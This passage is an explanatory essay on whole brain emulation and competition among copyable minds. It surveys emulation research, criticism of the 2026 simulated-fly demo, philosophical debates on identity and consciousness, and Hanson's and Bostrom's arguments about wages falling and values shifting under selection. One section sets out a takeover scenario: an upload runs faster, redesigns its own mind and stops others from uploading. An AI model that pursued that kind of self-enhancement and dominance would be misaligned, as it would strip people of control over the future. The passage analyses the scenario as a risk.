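# Failed Mind Uploading and Competing Machine Populations: The Risks to Humanity and the Proposed Alternatives

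## What are mind transfer and competing machine populations, and why do people fear them?

Mind transfer, or uploading, means moving a person's mind into a computer by copying the organisation of the brain. Nobody has uploaded a person, and it is unclear whether anyone ever will. A machine population is a large number of AI agents or copied minds that differ from one another, multiply at different rates and draw on the same resources. Both ideas feature in an argument that a transition to machine intelligence could go wrong without a sudden attack. Copied minds might lack what mattered in the originals, and machines competing for energy, hardware and money might crowd out people or the things people value. The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution", drafted in 2001 and published in 2004.

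### From a brain to a program

Whole brain emulation is the technical term for software that reproduces the workings of a whole brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. A running mind of this kind is called an emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories now attempt each stage, mostly on animals.

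Researchers first record the brain's activity while it is alive, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly or how quickly each cell responds. After death, they treat the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, remove the brain and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images the sections in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. Software aligns the images and traces each cell through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which nerve cell connects to which.

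This kind of mind uploading destroys the brain it copies. A connectome does nothing by itself, so modellers have to add equations for how neurons fire and how synapses strengthen or weaken, and tune them until the model reproduces the recordings. They then run the model on a computer connected to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Proponents of mind uploading hope to achieve it without knowing how a brain produces a thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided she understands the language. Building human-level AI from scratch would be more like writing the program anew. Sandberg and Bostrom say uploading requires a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts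 change from moment to moment. They concede that some understanding of function is needed, if only to tell which data matter. They also assume that below some level between the atom and the whole brain, the details stop affecting behaviour. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap, most participants placed the necessary level somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

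An emulation differs from a chatbot that imitates someone. A chatbot's language model learns from text, without anyone examining a brain, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on one person's diary. It can catch the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation because it matches the outputs, and reserve "emulation" for a model that reaches the same outputs through the same internal causes. The distinction is so far a matter of definition, because nobody has a human emulation to compare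 with the chatbot.

Nobody is close to having one, either. Complete connectomes exist for a worm with 302 neurons and for the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is, by the same survey's count, about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. Storing images of a whole human brain would take at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

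In early March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a digital fly walking under the control of a model of a fly's brain. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton responded within weeks by connecting a worm's neural wiring to a digital fly's body and training the combination until it walked. Both projects joined the brain to the body using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that can produce a convincing gait even when the brain is clearly the wrong one. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, acknowledged that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies, a group that works towards brain emulation itself, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Even the more hopeful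 forecasts run to decades. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that a human brain will run on a computer within its readers' lifetimes, but not within the next few years.

### What copying changes

Once a mind is software, whoever controls the hardware can treat it like any other file. Hanson worked out what this would allow. A technician could copy an upload's state to a second machine while the first kept running. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. If a mind had an accident, a saved backup could replace it. Faster hardware would make a mind run faster, so the rest of the world would seem slow to it.

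A new copy also needs no childhood and starts work as a trained adult, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories made hardware and somebody paid for it. A population of uploads might grow as much in an afternoon as a human population does in a generation.

The ability to delete emulations matters as much as the ability to copy them. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) points out that people work far better when rested and interested than they do on average. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and interested, start a new copy from that saved state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. It would also create an enormous number of very short lives, and much depends on whether the emulations mind being deleted.

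Almost all of this also applies to machine minds that did not begin as people. In a 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman argued that any software able to replace human labour would likewise be cheap to copy, and that the copies would diverge and interact with one another.

Easy copying with small differences also makes natural selection possible. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that selection needs three conditions: the members of a population must vary, their offspring must tend to inherit the variations, and some variants must propagate faster than others. These conditions do not require genes or life.

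Selection is the process by which variants that make more copies come to fill more of a population. The conditions that determine which variants those are make up the fitness function. For example, dandelions differ in the height of their flower stalks, and short plants tend to have short offspring. If somebody mows a lawn every week, the blade cuts the flowers off the tall stalks before they can seed but passes over the short ones. After some years the lawn is full of short dandelions, even though the person mowing wanted no dandelions at all. The fitness function in this case is the height of the blade.

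Emulations could meet all three conditions. They would differ in skill and temperament, a copy would inherit nearly everything from its original, and those that earned enough to pay for more hardware would multiply faster. Hanson pointed out that Darwinian change in values is so slow among ordinary humans that economic and cultural change outruns it, but among uploads it could keep up. Copying also transmits values far more reliably than upbringing does, which would give selection more inherited differences to act on. But meeting the three conditions does not determine how strong the selection would be or which traits it would spread.

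### The history of the idea

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, headed "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were developing much as living things had, with people doing the breeding, and that humans would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler was at least half joking. He imagined humans slowly losing their position because machines were convenient in daily life, not because of an uprising.

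Uploading entered the discussion much later, mainly through the roboticist Hans Moravec. The essay *Pattern Identity* retells the best-known scenario from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull and scans the brain from the surface inwards. In Moravec's version, the surgeon replaces each layer with a simulation as it goes, until the whole mind runs on a computer. Moravec welcomed the prospect. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) used a loose parallel with human evolution to predict that machine minds would develop from invertebrate-like to reptile-like, and then to robots that learn as mammals do. He also warned would-be immortals, in a passage quoted by Hanson (2000) in the mailing-list post *Re: Moravec article available*, that "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep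 improving and anyone who wants to last has to keep up with them.

In a 1994 essay, Hanson used economics to analyze what would happen if uploads arrived before anyone could write a human-level AI. He argued that copying would drive wages down and cause human values to start evolving again. He was not especially alarmed, because total wealth would grow and almost everyone could in principle be better off. If governments had to do something, he advised them to tax uploads rather than ban them. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a world should count as a success.

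Bostrom thought competition between machine minds might be catastrophic. His paper describes two ways it could leave a rich and intelligent civilisation with nothing in it worth having. Minds might hand over their functions to modules without consciousness, or they might stay conscious but give up everything except work. Shulman then asked how related emulations would treat one another. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", his term for groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice individual members for shared aims. He thought such groups could more easily take over the world on behalf of bad values, but could also more easily agree to end the competition that worried Bostrom.

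### The argument

Bostrom begins by arguing that we can't rely on further evolution, biological or technological, to keep producing better things. One might expect it to, because evolution started with single cells and arrived at creatures who write music. He calls this view Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. One of his objections is that even if progress had been inevitable up to now, the conditions that produced it could change.

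His other reply is that the progress may have been luck, and that the record cannot easily show otherwise. Somebody had to exist to observe the record, which creates an observation selection effect. Suppose that life arises on a great many planets, but on nearly all of them it dies out or never gets beyond slime. The few observers would all live on the exceptional planets, and each would find a long development from simple cells to intelligence, exactly as they would if evolution reliably produced intelligence everywhere. An observation that is equally likely on both hypotheses supports neither. People who study this kind of reasoning disagree about one step, since some of them count one's own existence as evidence that observers are common. Either way, the reply removes a ground for optimism but gives no reason to expect a bad future.

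The positive case takes several more steps, which the literature seldom sets out in one place:

1. Copyable minds or agents will exist. They may be emulations of people, or AI systems with no human original.
2. Transfer may lose what mattered in the person. An emulation might behave perfectly and feel nothing, or might be conscious and yet be somebody else. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal identity as separate tests of success, and leave both aside as too poorly understood to examine.
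3. Competition favours whatever makes the most copies of itself.
4. What makes the most copies need not be what people value.
5. Uncoordinated action cannot correct this. A person, firm or state that holds back for the sake of its values loses ground to those that do not.
6. So avoiding the outcome takes deliberate action. Bostrom has in mind coordination on the largest scale, under what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

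Bostrom claims only that nobody can rule out the bad outcome as the default, the course events would take if no one set out to change it, and does not predict that it will happen. Much of the paper's force comes from how little it claims, because a critic needs some reason to think that competition would preserve what people care about, and calling the scenarios far-fetched is not enough. But the claim is also compatible with a very small probability of the bad outcome, which may not justify a remedy as drastic as a single authority over the whole world.

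The steps do not all depend on one another. If uploading is impossible, step 2 no longer applies, but the rest still applies to AI agents that were never people. Even if uploading works perfectly, so that every emulation is conscious and is the same person as before, the competition among emulations can still go badly. The argument depends mostly on steps 3 to 5, which would fail if the competition were mild, if people kept control over what gets copied, or if the winning traits were worth keeping.

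## How could a mind transfer fail, and when would that harm humanity?

A mind transfer could fail in three ways. The copy might behave differently from the original person, it might behave the same but be someone else, or it might behave the same but feel nothing. Friends and employers might notice a change in behaviour, but in the other two cases the copy would tell them that the transfer had worked.

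### A copy that behaves wrongly

A neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses and fires when its voltage passes a threshold, all within milliseconds. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published good equations for this in 1952, but many brain models now use a much simpler version called leaky integrate-and-fire. In this version, incoming signals add charge to the cell while some charge leaks away, and if the voltage reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. To simulate a network of these cells, a programmer needs to know which cells connect, whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strong it is.

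In a living brain, the strengths of synapses keep changing. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker for a few seconds after a burst of activity. Other changes build up over minutes or hours and can last for years, and over days or weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The rules that govern these changes are the brain's update rules. Under one well-studied rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell tends to fire just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it tends to fire just after. Neuroscientists measured that rule by stimulating cells in the laboratory. Nobody knows how well it describes a brain in everyday life, when hormones, sleep and gene activity also affect synapses.

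An emulation with the fast dynamics but no update rules is "frozen". It might answer a question, since activity can circulate through fixed connections for a while, but nothing that happened to it would have a lasting effect on it. The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories of events after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes in 1953. Yet Molaison still got better with practice at tracing a star in a mirror, whereas a frozen emulation would not improve.

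Anyone who dealt with a frozen copy for a day would see that something was wrong, but slightly wrong update rules would be much harder to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that an error makes one synapse grow 0.1% stronger each day than it should. After a week nobody could tell. After a year the synapse would be 44% too strong, and after ten years it would be about 38 times as strong as it should be. Real brains restrain runaway synapses, so errors would rarely compound this steadily. But the emulation would have to get those restraints right too, because they are also update rules.

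The effects of drugs and hormones give some idea of how a copy with slightly wrong brain chemistry might behave. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), a critique of whole brain emulation, points out that antidepressants change the brain's chemistry but not its wiring, and that testosterone levels help to predict aggression. The copy might resemble its original on a long course of some unknown medication. It would have the right memories and voice, but it would take different lessons from its experiences, and after some years it might want different things.

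This would be hard to show, because people also change over ten years and the scan destroys the brain, leaving no original for comparison.

### How much of a brain anyone can copy

Mapping a brain's wiring is progressing much faster than recording its activity. Researchers can take as long as they like to slice and photograph dead tissue, but they must record activity while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to persist in mammals for the foreseeable future. Their figures for the four animals most studied in laboratories are roughly as follows.

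| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten datasets | About 50% of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% |

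The last column makes the recordings look better than they are. Most come from calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow. It typically takes between one and 30 readings a second, too few to catch single spikes in many kinds of neuron. Sessions last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head clamped, and even the longest recordings cover at most a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. To learn the update rules, researchers would have to watch the same synapses change over days, but the electron microscopes that resolve synapses so well work only on dead tissue.

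The wiring maps also contain very little about the chemistry of synapses, because electron microscopy mainly shows their shape. Brains use hundreds of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Recording alone is often not enough to determine a model's settings, because many different settings can reproduce the same activity. Experimenters also have to switch particular cells on and off and observe the effects. The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply this to mammals whose brains nobody can record in full. No one has tested whether what is learned from fish and flies will carry over to people.

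The field's own minimum standard does not rule out an emulation that cannot learn. In the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require a minimal emulation to cover nearly all neurons, follow an accurate wiring map, distinguish types of cell and run at the speed of spiking. They don't list learning as a requirement, though they warn in the full survey that a model can meet the minimum and still be unfaithful. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, set a higher bar in his essay for Asimov Press. He counts changes in wiring due to activity as essential, along with hormones and some cells other than neurons, and he writes that no existing model has all the essential parts.

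Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but in four decades nobody has turned that map into a working copy of its brain. The best-known attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive smell, but its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng concludes from the worm that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Mandelbaum cites neuromodulators, which act on every neuron and synapse in the worm, as a likely reason.

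Models of larger brains either cover a small part of the brain or are crude. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes a model of 230,000 neurons from the mouse's visual cortex, about 0.3% of the animal's total. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, but had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan. According to Schons, the scan's resolution was a million times coarser than the width of a cell. The team also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have had. The Allen Institute's article gives an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish larva.

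### The simulated fly of March 2026

Eon Systems has made the boldest claim so far to have transferred an animal's mind. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the company's simulated fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". In the same thread he conceded that the model has no plasticity rules and that the fly cannot form long-term memories, so by his own description it is at best a frozen emulation.

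Two days later, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes a loop. Events in a virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg or dust settling on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 simplified cells. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate real flies, carry out the movement. The movement changes what the virtual fly senses, and the loop starts again.

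A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a handful of them. Eon's engineers manually set how strongly the brain's signals act on the body. Activity in the visual system had so little effect on behaviour that the company calls it "somewhat 'decorative'". Eon also warns against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

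*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why the video is such weak evidence. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. The virtual body could already walk and groom, so a short script that made it groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (Carboncopies Foundation, 2026) proposes looking inside the brain model instead, for example to test whether the digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one and whether it carries the memories of a particular fly.

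Eon's fly fails that last test because it doesn't copy any particular fly. The model combines wiring and other data from several animals, as The Verge noted in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained that nobody had explained the 91% figure and added that the simulated fly does not fly. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the team was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. Andregg defended calling it an upload, arguing that uploading comes in degrees.

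The work has some value. The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who used little more than the wiring to predict which neurons respond to sugar or to a touch on the antennae. Their predictions matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, so wiring holds a good deal of information about function. Shiu also worked on Eon's fly and is an author of the State of Brain Emulation survey. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in Eon.

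One gap narrowed in 2026, when researchers at the Janelia campus in Virginia, with help from Google, released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon used it in projects that had the fly playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined their code and found that most of the projects did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One programmer told him that the fly had learned a single track of the game and could not play the others.

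### A copy that is somebody else

Even if the update rules are right and the copy behaves for decades as the original would have, no brain recording would settle whether it is the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues leave personality and consciousness out of their survey.

Philosophers usually start from a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller steps into a teletransporter on Earth. A scanner records the state of every cell and destroys his body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. The duplicate remembers pressing the button and believes he has travelled. In a second version, a newer scanner leaves the body intact, so the traveller walks out on Earth and can talk to his duplicate on Mars. But the scan has damaged the traveller's heart, and he will die within days. Few people in his position would take much comfort from the duplicate,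 even though he is exactly like the one in the first version, where the traveller seemed to have survived.

Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of memories, intentions and character traits that link a person at one time to a person at another, directly or through overlapping chains. Suppose the machine built two duplicates. They could not both be the traveller, because they would be two different people. But each would be linked to him just as closely as a single duplicate would have been, and it would be strange to say he had died because the process succeeded twice. On Parfit's view, a perfect upload is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not it is strictly the same person.

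Others think that a person is a living animal. If so, the scan kills the person and the emulation is a very good likeness. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted by the McGovern Institute, says that she is her body as much as her thoughts. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the idea that a mind is a program, because a program is an abstract pattern that can run in many places at once, whereas a person is one particular thing with one history. Copying the pattern would therefore produce another instance of it without transferring the person.

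The speed of the transfer may also matter. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers imagined replacing 1% of a man's brain every month until, after 100 months, none of the original was left. It is hard to pick a month in which he died. But small steps sometimes add up to a large change, as when a man goes bald hair by hair. The argument also doesn't cover slicing a dead brain and starting a program afterwards, which is the only kind of procedure that present techniques point towards.

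Professional philosophers disagree, and more are pessimistic than hopeful. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 36% accepted or leaned towards the view that the teletransporter's passenger survives, and 31% chose death. In 2020 the figures were about 35% and 40%. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and about 28% answered survival and 54% death. A poll can't settle who is right, and the emulation question did not separate slow replacement from destructive scanning, but the result makes it hard to treat this kind of failure as a remote possibility.

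### A copy that feels nothing

Chalmers also made the best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain has no experience, then experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron or faded along the way. A sudden loss would make one cell out of billions absurdly important. If experience faded, then halfway through, the person would see only a washed-out pink while sincerely reporting a vivid red, even though their reasoning was unimpaired. Chalmers found both outcomes hard to believe and concluded that experience most likely survives the whole operation.

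John Searle had considered the same operation three years earlier, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), and took seriously an outcome that Chalmers rejects. As the chips go in, the patient might notice that he is going blind, try to say so, and hear his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. Chalmers replied that noticing and trying to speak are things a brain does, so if the chips do exactly what the neurons did, nothing remains that could produce the patient's new, horrified thoughts. This reply is strong against anyone who thinks that thoughts depend on what the brain's parts do. Searle held that they depend on the brain's biological powers, which he thought a computer simulation would lack, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet.

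Schneider's reply is more practical. The argument from gradual replacement concerns a perfect duplicate, and perhaps only a neuron does everything a neuron does. She suggests testing this by replacing part of a volunteer's brain with a chip and asking whether the volunteer has lost any experience. The test could expose a bad chip, but a chip that reproduced all the old signals would lead the volunteer to say nothing had changed, even if some experience had been lost. Real emulations would also be approximations, and the rougher they are, the less the argument supports them.

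Mandelbaum assumes for the sake of argument that the mind is wholly physical, but still sees a way that a transferred mind could lack consciousness. He compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. The first requires a further thought about that state, and the second requires that the state be available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so a computer could be conscious. The third, the biological theory, ties consciousness to the particular electrical and chemical mechanisms of nervous tissue. If that theory is true, no program running on ordinary chips will feel anything, however well it behaves.

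The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory with evidence from a classic experiment. People glimpse three rows of four letters and seem to see all twelve. If the experimenter then points to a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can use or report, which would contradict the rival theories. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of very few still in contention, not that it is true. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch also argued in 2015 that a conventional computer would feel nothing, even while simulating a brain perfectly. They relied on a different theory, which measures consciousness by a system's physical causes and effects.

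Mandelbaum also argues that an unfeeling upload might be useless. Desires seem to involve feelings, and an agent without desires has no reason to do anything. If so, people would notice the failure at once, because the upload would do nothing. The argument works best against a copy of the wiring alone, which might lack the chemistry of motivation. It is weaker against a copy that reproduces every cause of the original's behaviour. If the same cells fire in the same order, the simulated arm reaches for the simulated cup whether or not the upload feels thirst. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan required whatever level of detail turned out to matter, chemistry included. That makes the plan harder to refute, though it would also take longer to achieve.

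### Agar's wager

Anyone offered an upload would have to decide while philosophers still disagree about whether computers can have conscious minds. Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), advised refusing, with an argument modelled on Pascal's wager about belief in God. If computers can be conscious, a person who uploads gains a longer and more capable life, while one who declines misses out but goes on living, with whatever advanced medicine exists by then. If they can't, as Searle thought, the person who uploads dies and the one who declines loses nothing. Agar thought the possible gain too small to justify the risk of death.

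The conclusion depends on how valuable each outcome is. Let *p* be the chance that uploading kills, *U* the value of a successful upload's life and *B* the value of carrying on in the body. Uploading has the higher expected value only if (1 − *p*) × *U* is greater than *B*. If *p* is 30%, *U* would have to be at least 43% higher than *B*. Agar could reply that medicine would keep *B* high. An enthusiast who expects thousands of extra years would say that *U* is many times larger than *B*, and would accept even a fairly high *p*.

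In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy objected that a rule against anything that might kill you forbids far too much, including crossing the road, and that Agar had overestimated the chance of death. Agar answered that his case rested on comparing risks and benefits, not on a blanket rule. His reply is stronger than Levy's objection, since the formula gives a sensible result for crossing the road. But the formula also applies to people with weeks to live. For them *B* is close to zero, so almost any chance of success makes uploading worthwhile, and they would probably be the first to do it.

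### When a private loss becomes a danger to everyone

So far the loss falls on the person who uploads. It could endanger everyone if transfers fail for a shared reason. Suppose a million people upload and each transfer has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, like flaws in separate pieces of tissue, about 300,000 people are lost. The number would almost certainly be within 1,500 of that, and the chance of losing all million is practically zero. If instead the method itself has a 30% chance of being faulty, and a faulty method fails for everyone, the expected loss is still 300,000, but there is a 30% chance of losing all million people and a 70% chance of losing none.

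The 30% is only an example, but failures of identity and consciousness would be shared by all uploads. If a program on a digital computer can't feel, no upload feels, and if destructive scanning ends a person's life, it does so for everyone scanned that way. Faults in behaviour can be individual or shared. A torn slice of brain harms one upload, whereas an update rule that leaves out an important molecule affects them all. Copying can also spread an individual fault. If an employer makes a million copies of one excellent worker, every copy has any flaw in the original scan.

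If half the people used one transfer method and half used another, and each method had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of losing everyone would drop from 30% to 9%. Using different methods wouldn't protect against a fault they share, such as one caused by running on digital hardware.

A shared failure is most dangerous when nobody can detect it. If the first hundred uploads came out confused or violent, the next hundred people would cancel, but uploads that were unconscious and otherwise perfect would thank their doctors and recommend the procedure to their families. The dying would go first because they have little to lose, which is also why Agar's wager fails for them, and their apparent recovery would reassure the healthy.

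Even then, a million people are only about one in 8,000 of those now alive. Their deaths would be a catastrophe on the scale of a war, but humanity would survive. The loss threatens humanity as a whole only if nearly everyone uploads, or if the uploads come to own and run so much that the remaining humans no longer shape the future. The harm also depends on the kind of failure. If the uploads are conscious but are not the people they came from, many people have died and been replaced by others with the same memories and affections. Parfit might have said that little of importance was lost. If the uploads are not conscious, the result could be a busy and prosperous civilisation in which nobody experiences anything.

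### One upload gets ahead

An upload that works perfectly could still endanger everyone else. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a takeover by a "transcending upload". In this scenario, uploading arrives before human-level AI, and someone uploads successfully, with memories, values and consciousness intact. As software, this person can run faster, use more hardware and improve the design of their own mind. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If the process is sudden, the upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays roughly the same, invents technologies that nobody can match, and stops others from uploading. The future then follows the preferences of one person, who may be selfish. Bostrom classed this outcome as a "shriek", in which some advanced form of life survives but realises only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable.

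A single hostile upload would need a good deal of luck to win outright, including a long lead and nobody in a position to switch it off. AI is far ahead of brain emulation at present, so the first human upload would probably enter a world that already had powerful machines. Redesigning a mind also requires understanding how it works, and emulation was attractive because it could copy a brain without that understanding. An upload could run faster with only better hardware, but so could rivals with similar hardware.

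Speed would also make copying errors worse. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through ten years in less than four days. If its update rules were slightly wrong, it would accumulate ten years of drift in those four days, so a weekly review would usually come too late to prevent it. Andregg advertises uploads that run faster than real time, can be edited, and remain "aligned, with your values", but the speed and the editing would both make that alignment harder to maintain.

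## Why might competition among copyable minds destroy what people value?

Competition could go badly even if every mind transfer produced a conscious emulation that was still the same person. The trouble would begin with wages, for reasons Robin Hanson explained in his 1994 essay using the example of a lawyer who drafts contracts.

### How copying drives wages down

The lawyer is an emulation with no particular wish for more people like herself, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would have to start from scratch. She will probably agree if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. When wages are high, she may agree even if the copy has to begin life in debt for its hardware.

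Each such lawyer will keep allowing copies as long as her income stays above some minimum. Many others would refuse altogether, but this makes little difference if a few accept and don't band together to keep wages up. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage falls towards the lowest amount that any one capable lawyer will take. By then, copies of that lawyer may make up a large share of the profession, and many other lawyers will have lost their jobs.

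Suppose, as a made-up example, that the hourly wage for some kind of work is 100 divided by the square root of the number of copies doing it. An hour on the necessary hardware costs 1, and the emulations will work for as little as 1 an hour. A single copy earns 100 an hour, four copies earn 50 each, and a hundred earn 10 each. Investors can profit by adding copies until the wage falls to 1, at 10,000 copies. Growing from one copy to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, so if the population doubled every week, the wage would fall by 99% in about three months.

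Total wealth still rises. The 10,000 copies together earn 10,000 an hour, a hundred times what the first one earned, though they spend all of it on hardware. If employers pay each copy what the last one hired adds to output, output in this example is always twice the wage bill. The owners of land, factories and firms collect the other half, which rises from 100 to 10,000 an hour. Hanson could therefore predict both falling wages and growing wealth, and for the same reason he advised people to hold a spread of assets instead of relying on their pay.

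If one company controlled every copy, it would instead stop at 2,500 copies and a wage of 2, because each further copy would add less to total earnings than its hardware costs. The company would make a profit of 2,500 an hour, whereas at 10,000 copies there is no profit. Competitors eliminate that profit, since anyone who can run a similar worker for 1 an hour has a reason to undercut a wage of 2.

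Real wages would probably stay a little above the cost of hardware. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would also have to cover the cost of training, divided among all the trained copies, plus enough margin to attract a second productive competitor. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and technicians had found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

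Emulations' lives could differ greatly within a factor of four. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on his blog, Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey asked whether Hanson meant wages 1% above subsistence or 50% above it. A commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical. If an emulation pays for its hardware around the clock and its hourly pay is 1% above its hourly running costs, it can afford to stop work for about 14 minutes in every 24 hours. At 10% it can stop for just over two hours, and at 50% for eight.

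Wages near subsistence would be a return to an old pattern. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that higher incomes lead to more surviving children, whose labour then drives wages back down. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives two reasons why this hasn't happened over the last two centuries. The first is that people want far fewer children than they could support. Hardly any men, for example, try to maximise their descendants by donating to as many sperm banks as they can. The second is that human reproduction is slow, since pregnancy takes months and growing up takes years.

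Copying removes the biological delay in reproduction at once, and it would soon remove the reluctance to reproduce too, because minds reluctant to copy themselves would make few copies. Bostrom adds that a government that promised every emulation a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would go bankrupt however fast its economy grew. Settling other planets would only postpone the problem. Even colonists spreading at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that grows only as the square of time, while a population of copies can grow exponentially.

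These effects may not show up early. In the simple growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first take only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest and make human workers more productive at the rest, so wages rise. Wages fall later, once machines can do most jobs. Rising wages in the first years would therefore be poor evidence against the argument.

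### Which minds would multiply

Hanson expected that as wages fell, the emulations still making copies would be an unusual group of capable people who would work for little and who valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for such people, because they would be the most likely to repay.

Hanson thought that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whatever values gave a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments. He did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that made copies just for the pleasure of having them would grow quickly for a while, then fall behind as its money ran out. A successful lineage could keep any leisure that improved its work enough to pay for itself, but would lose what he called "frills". Children would be a poor investment, since they cost a great deal and copying supplies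 trained adults, but Hanson thought the wish to have them might be the hardest value to change.

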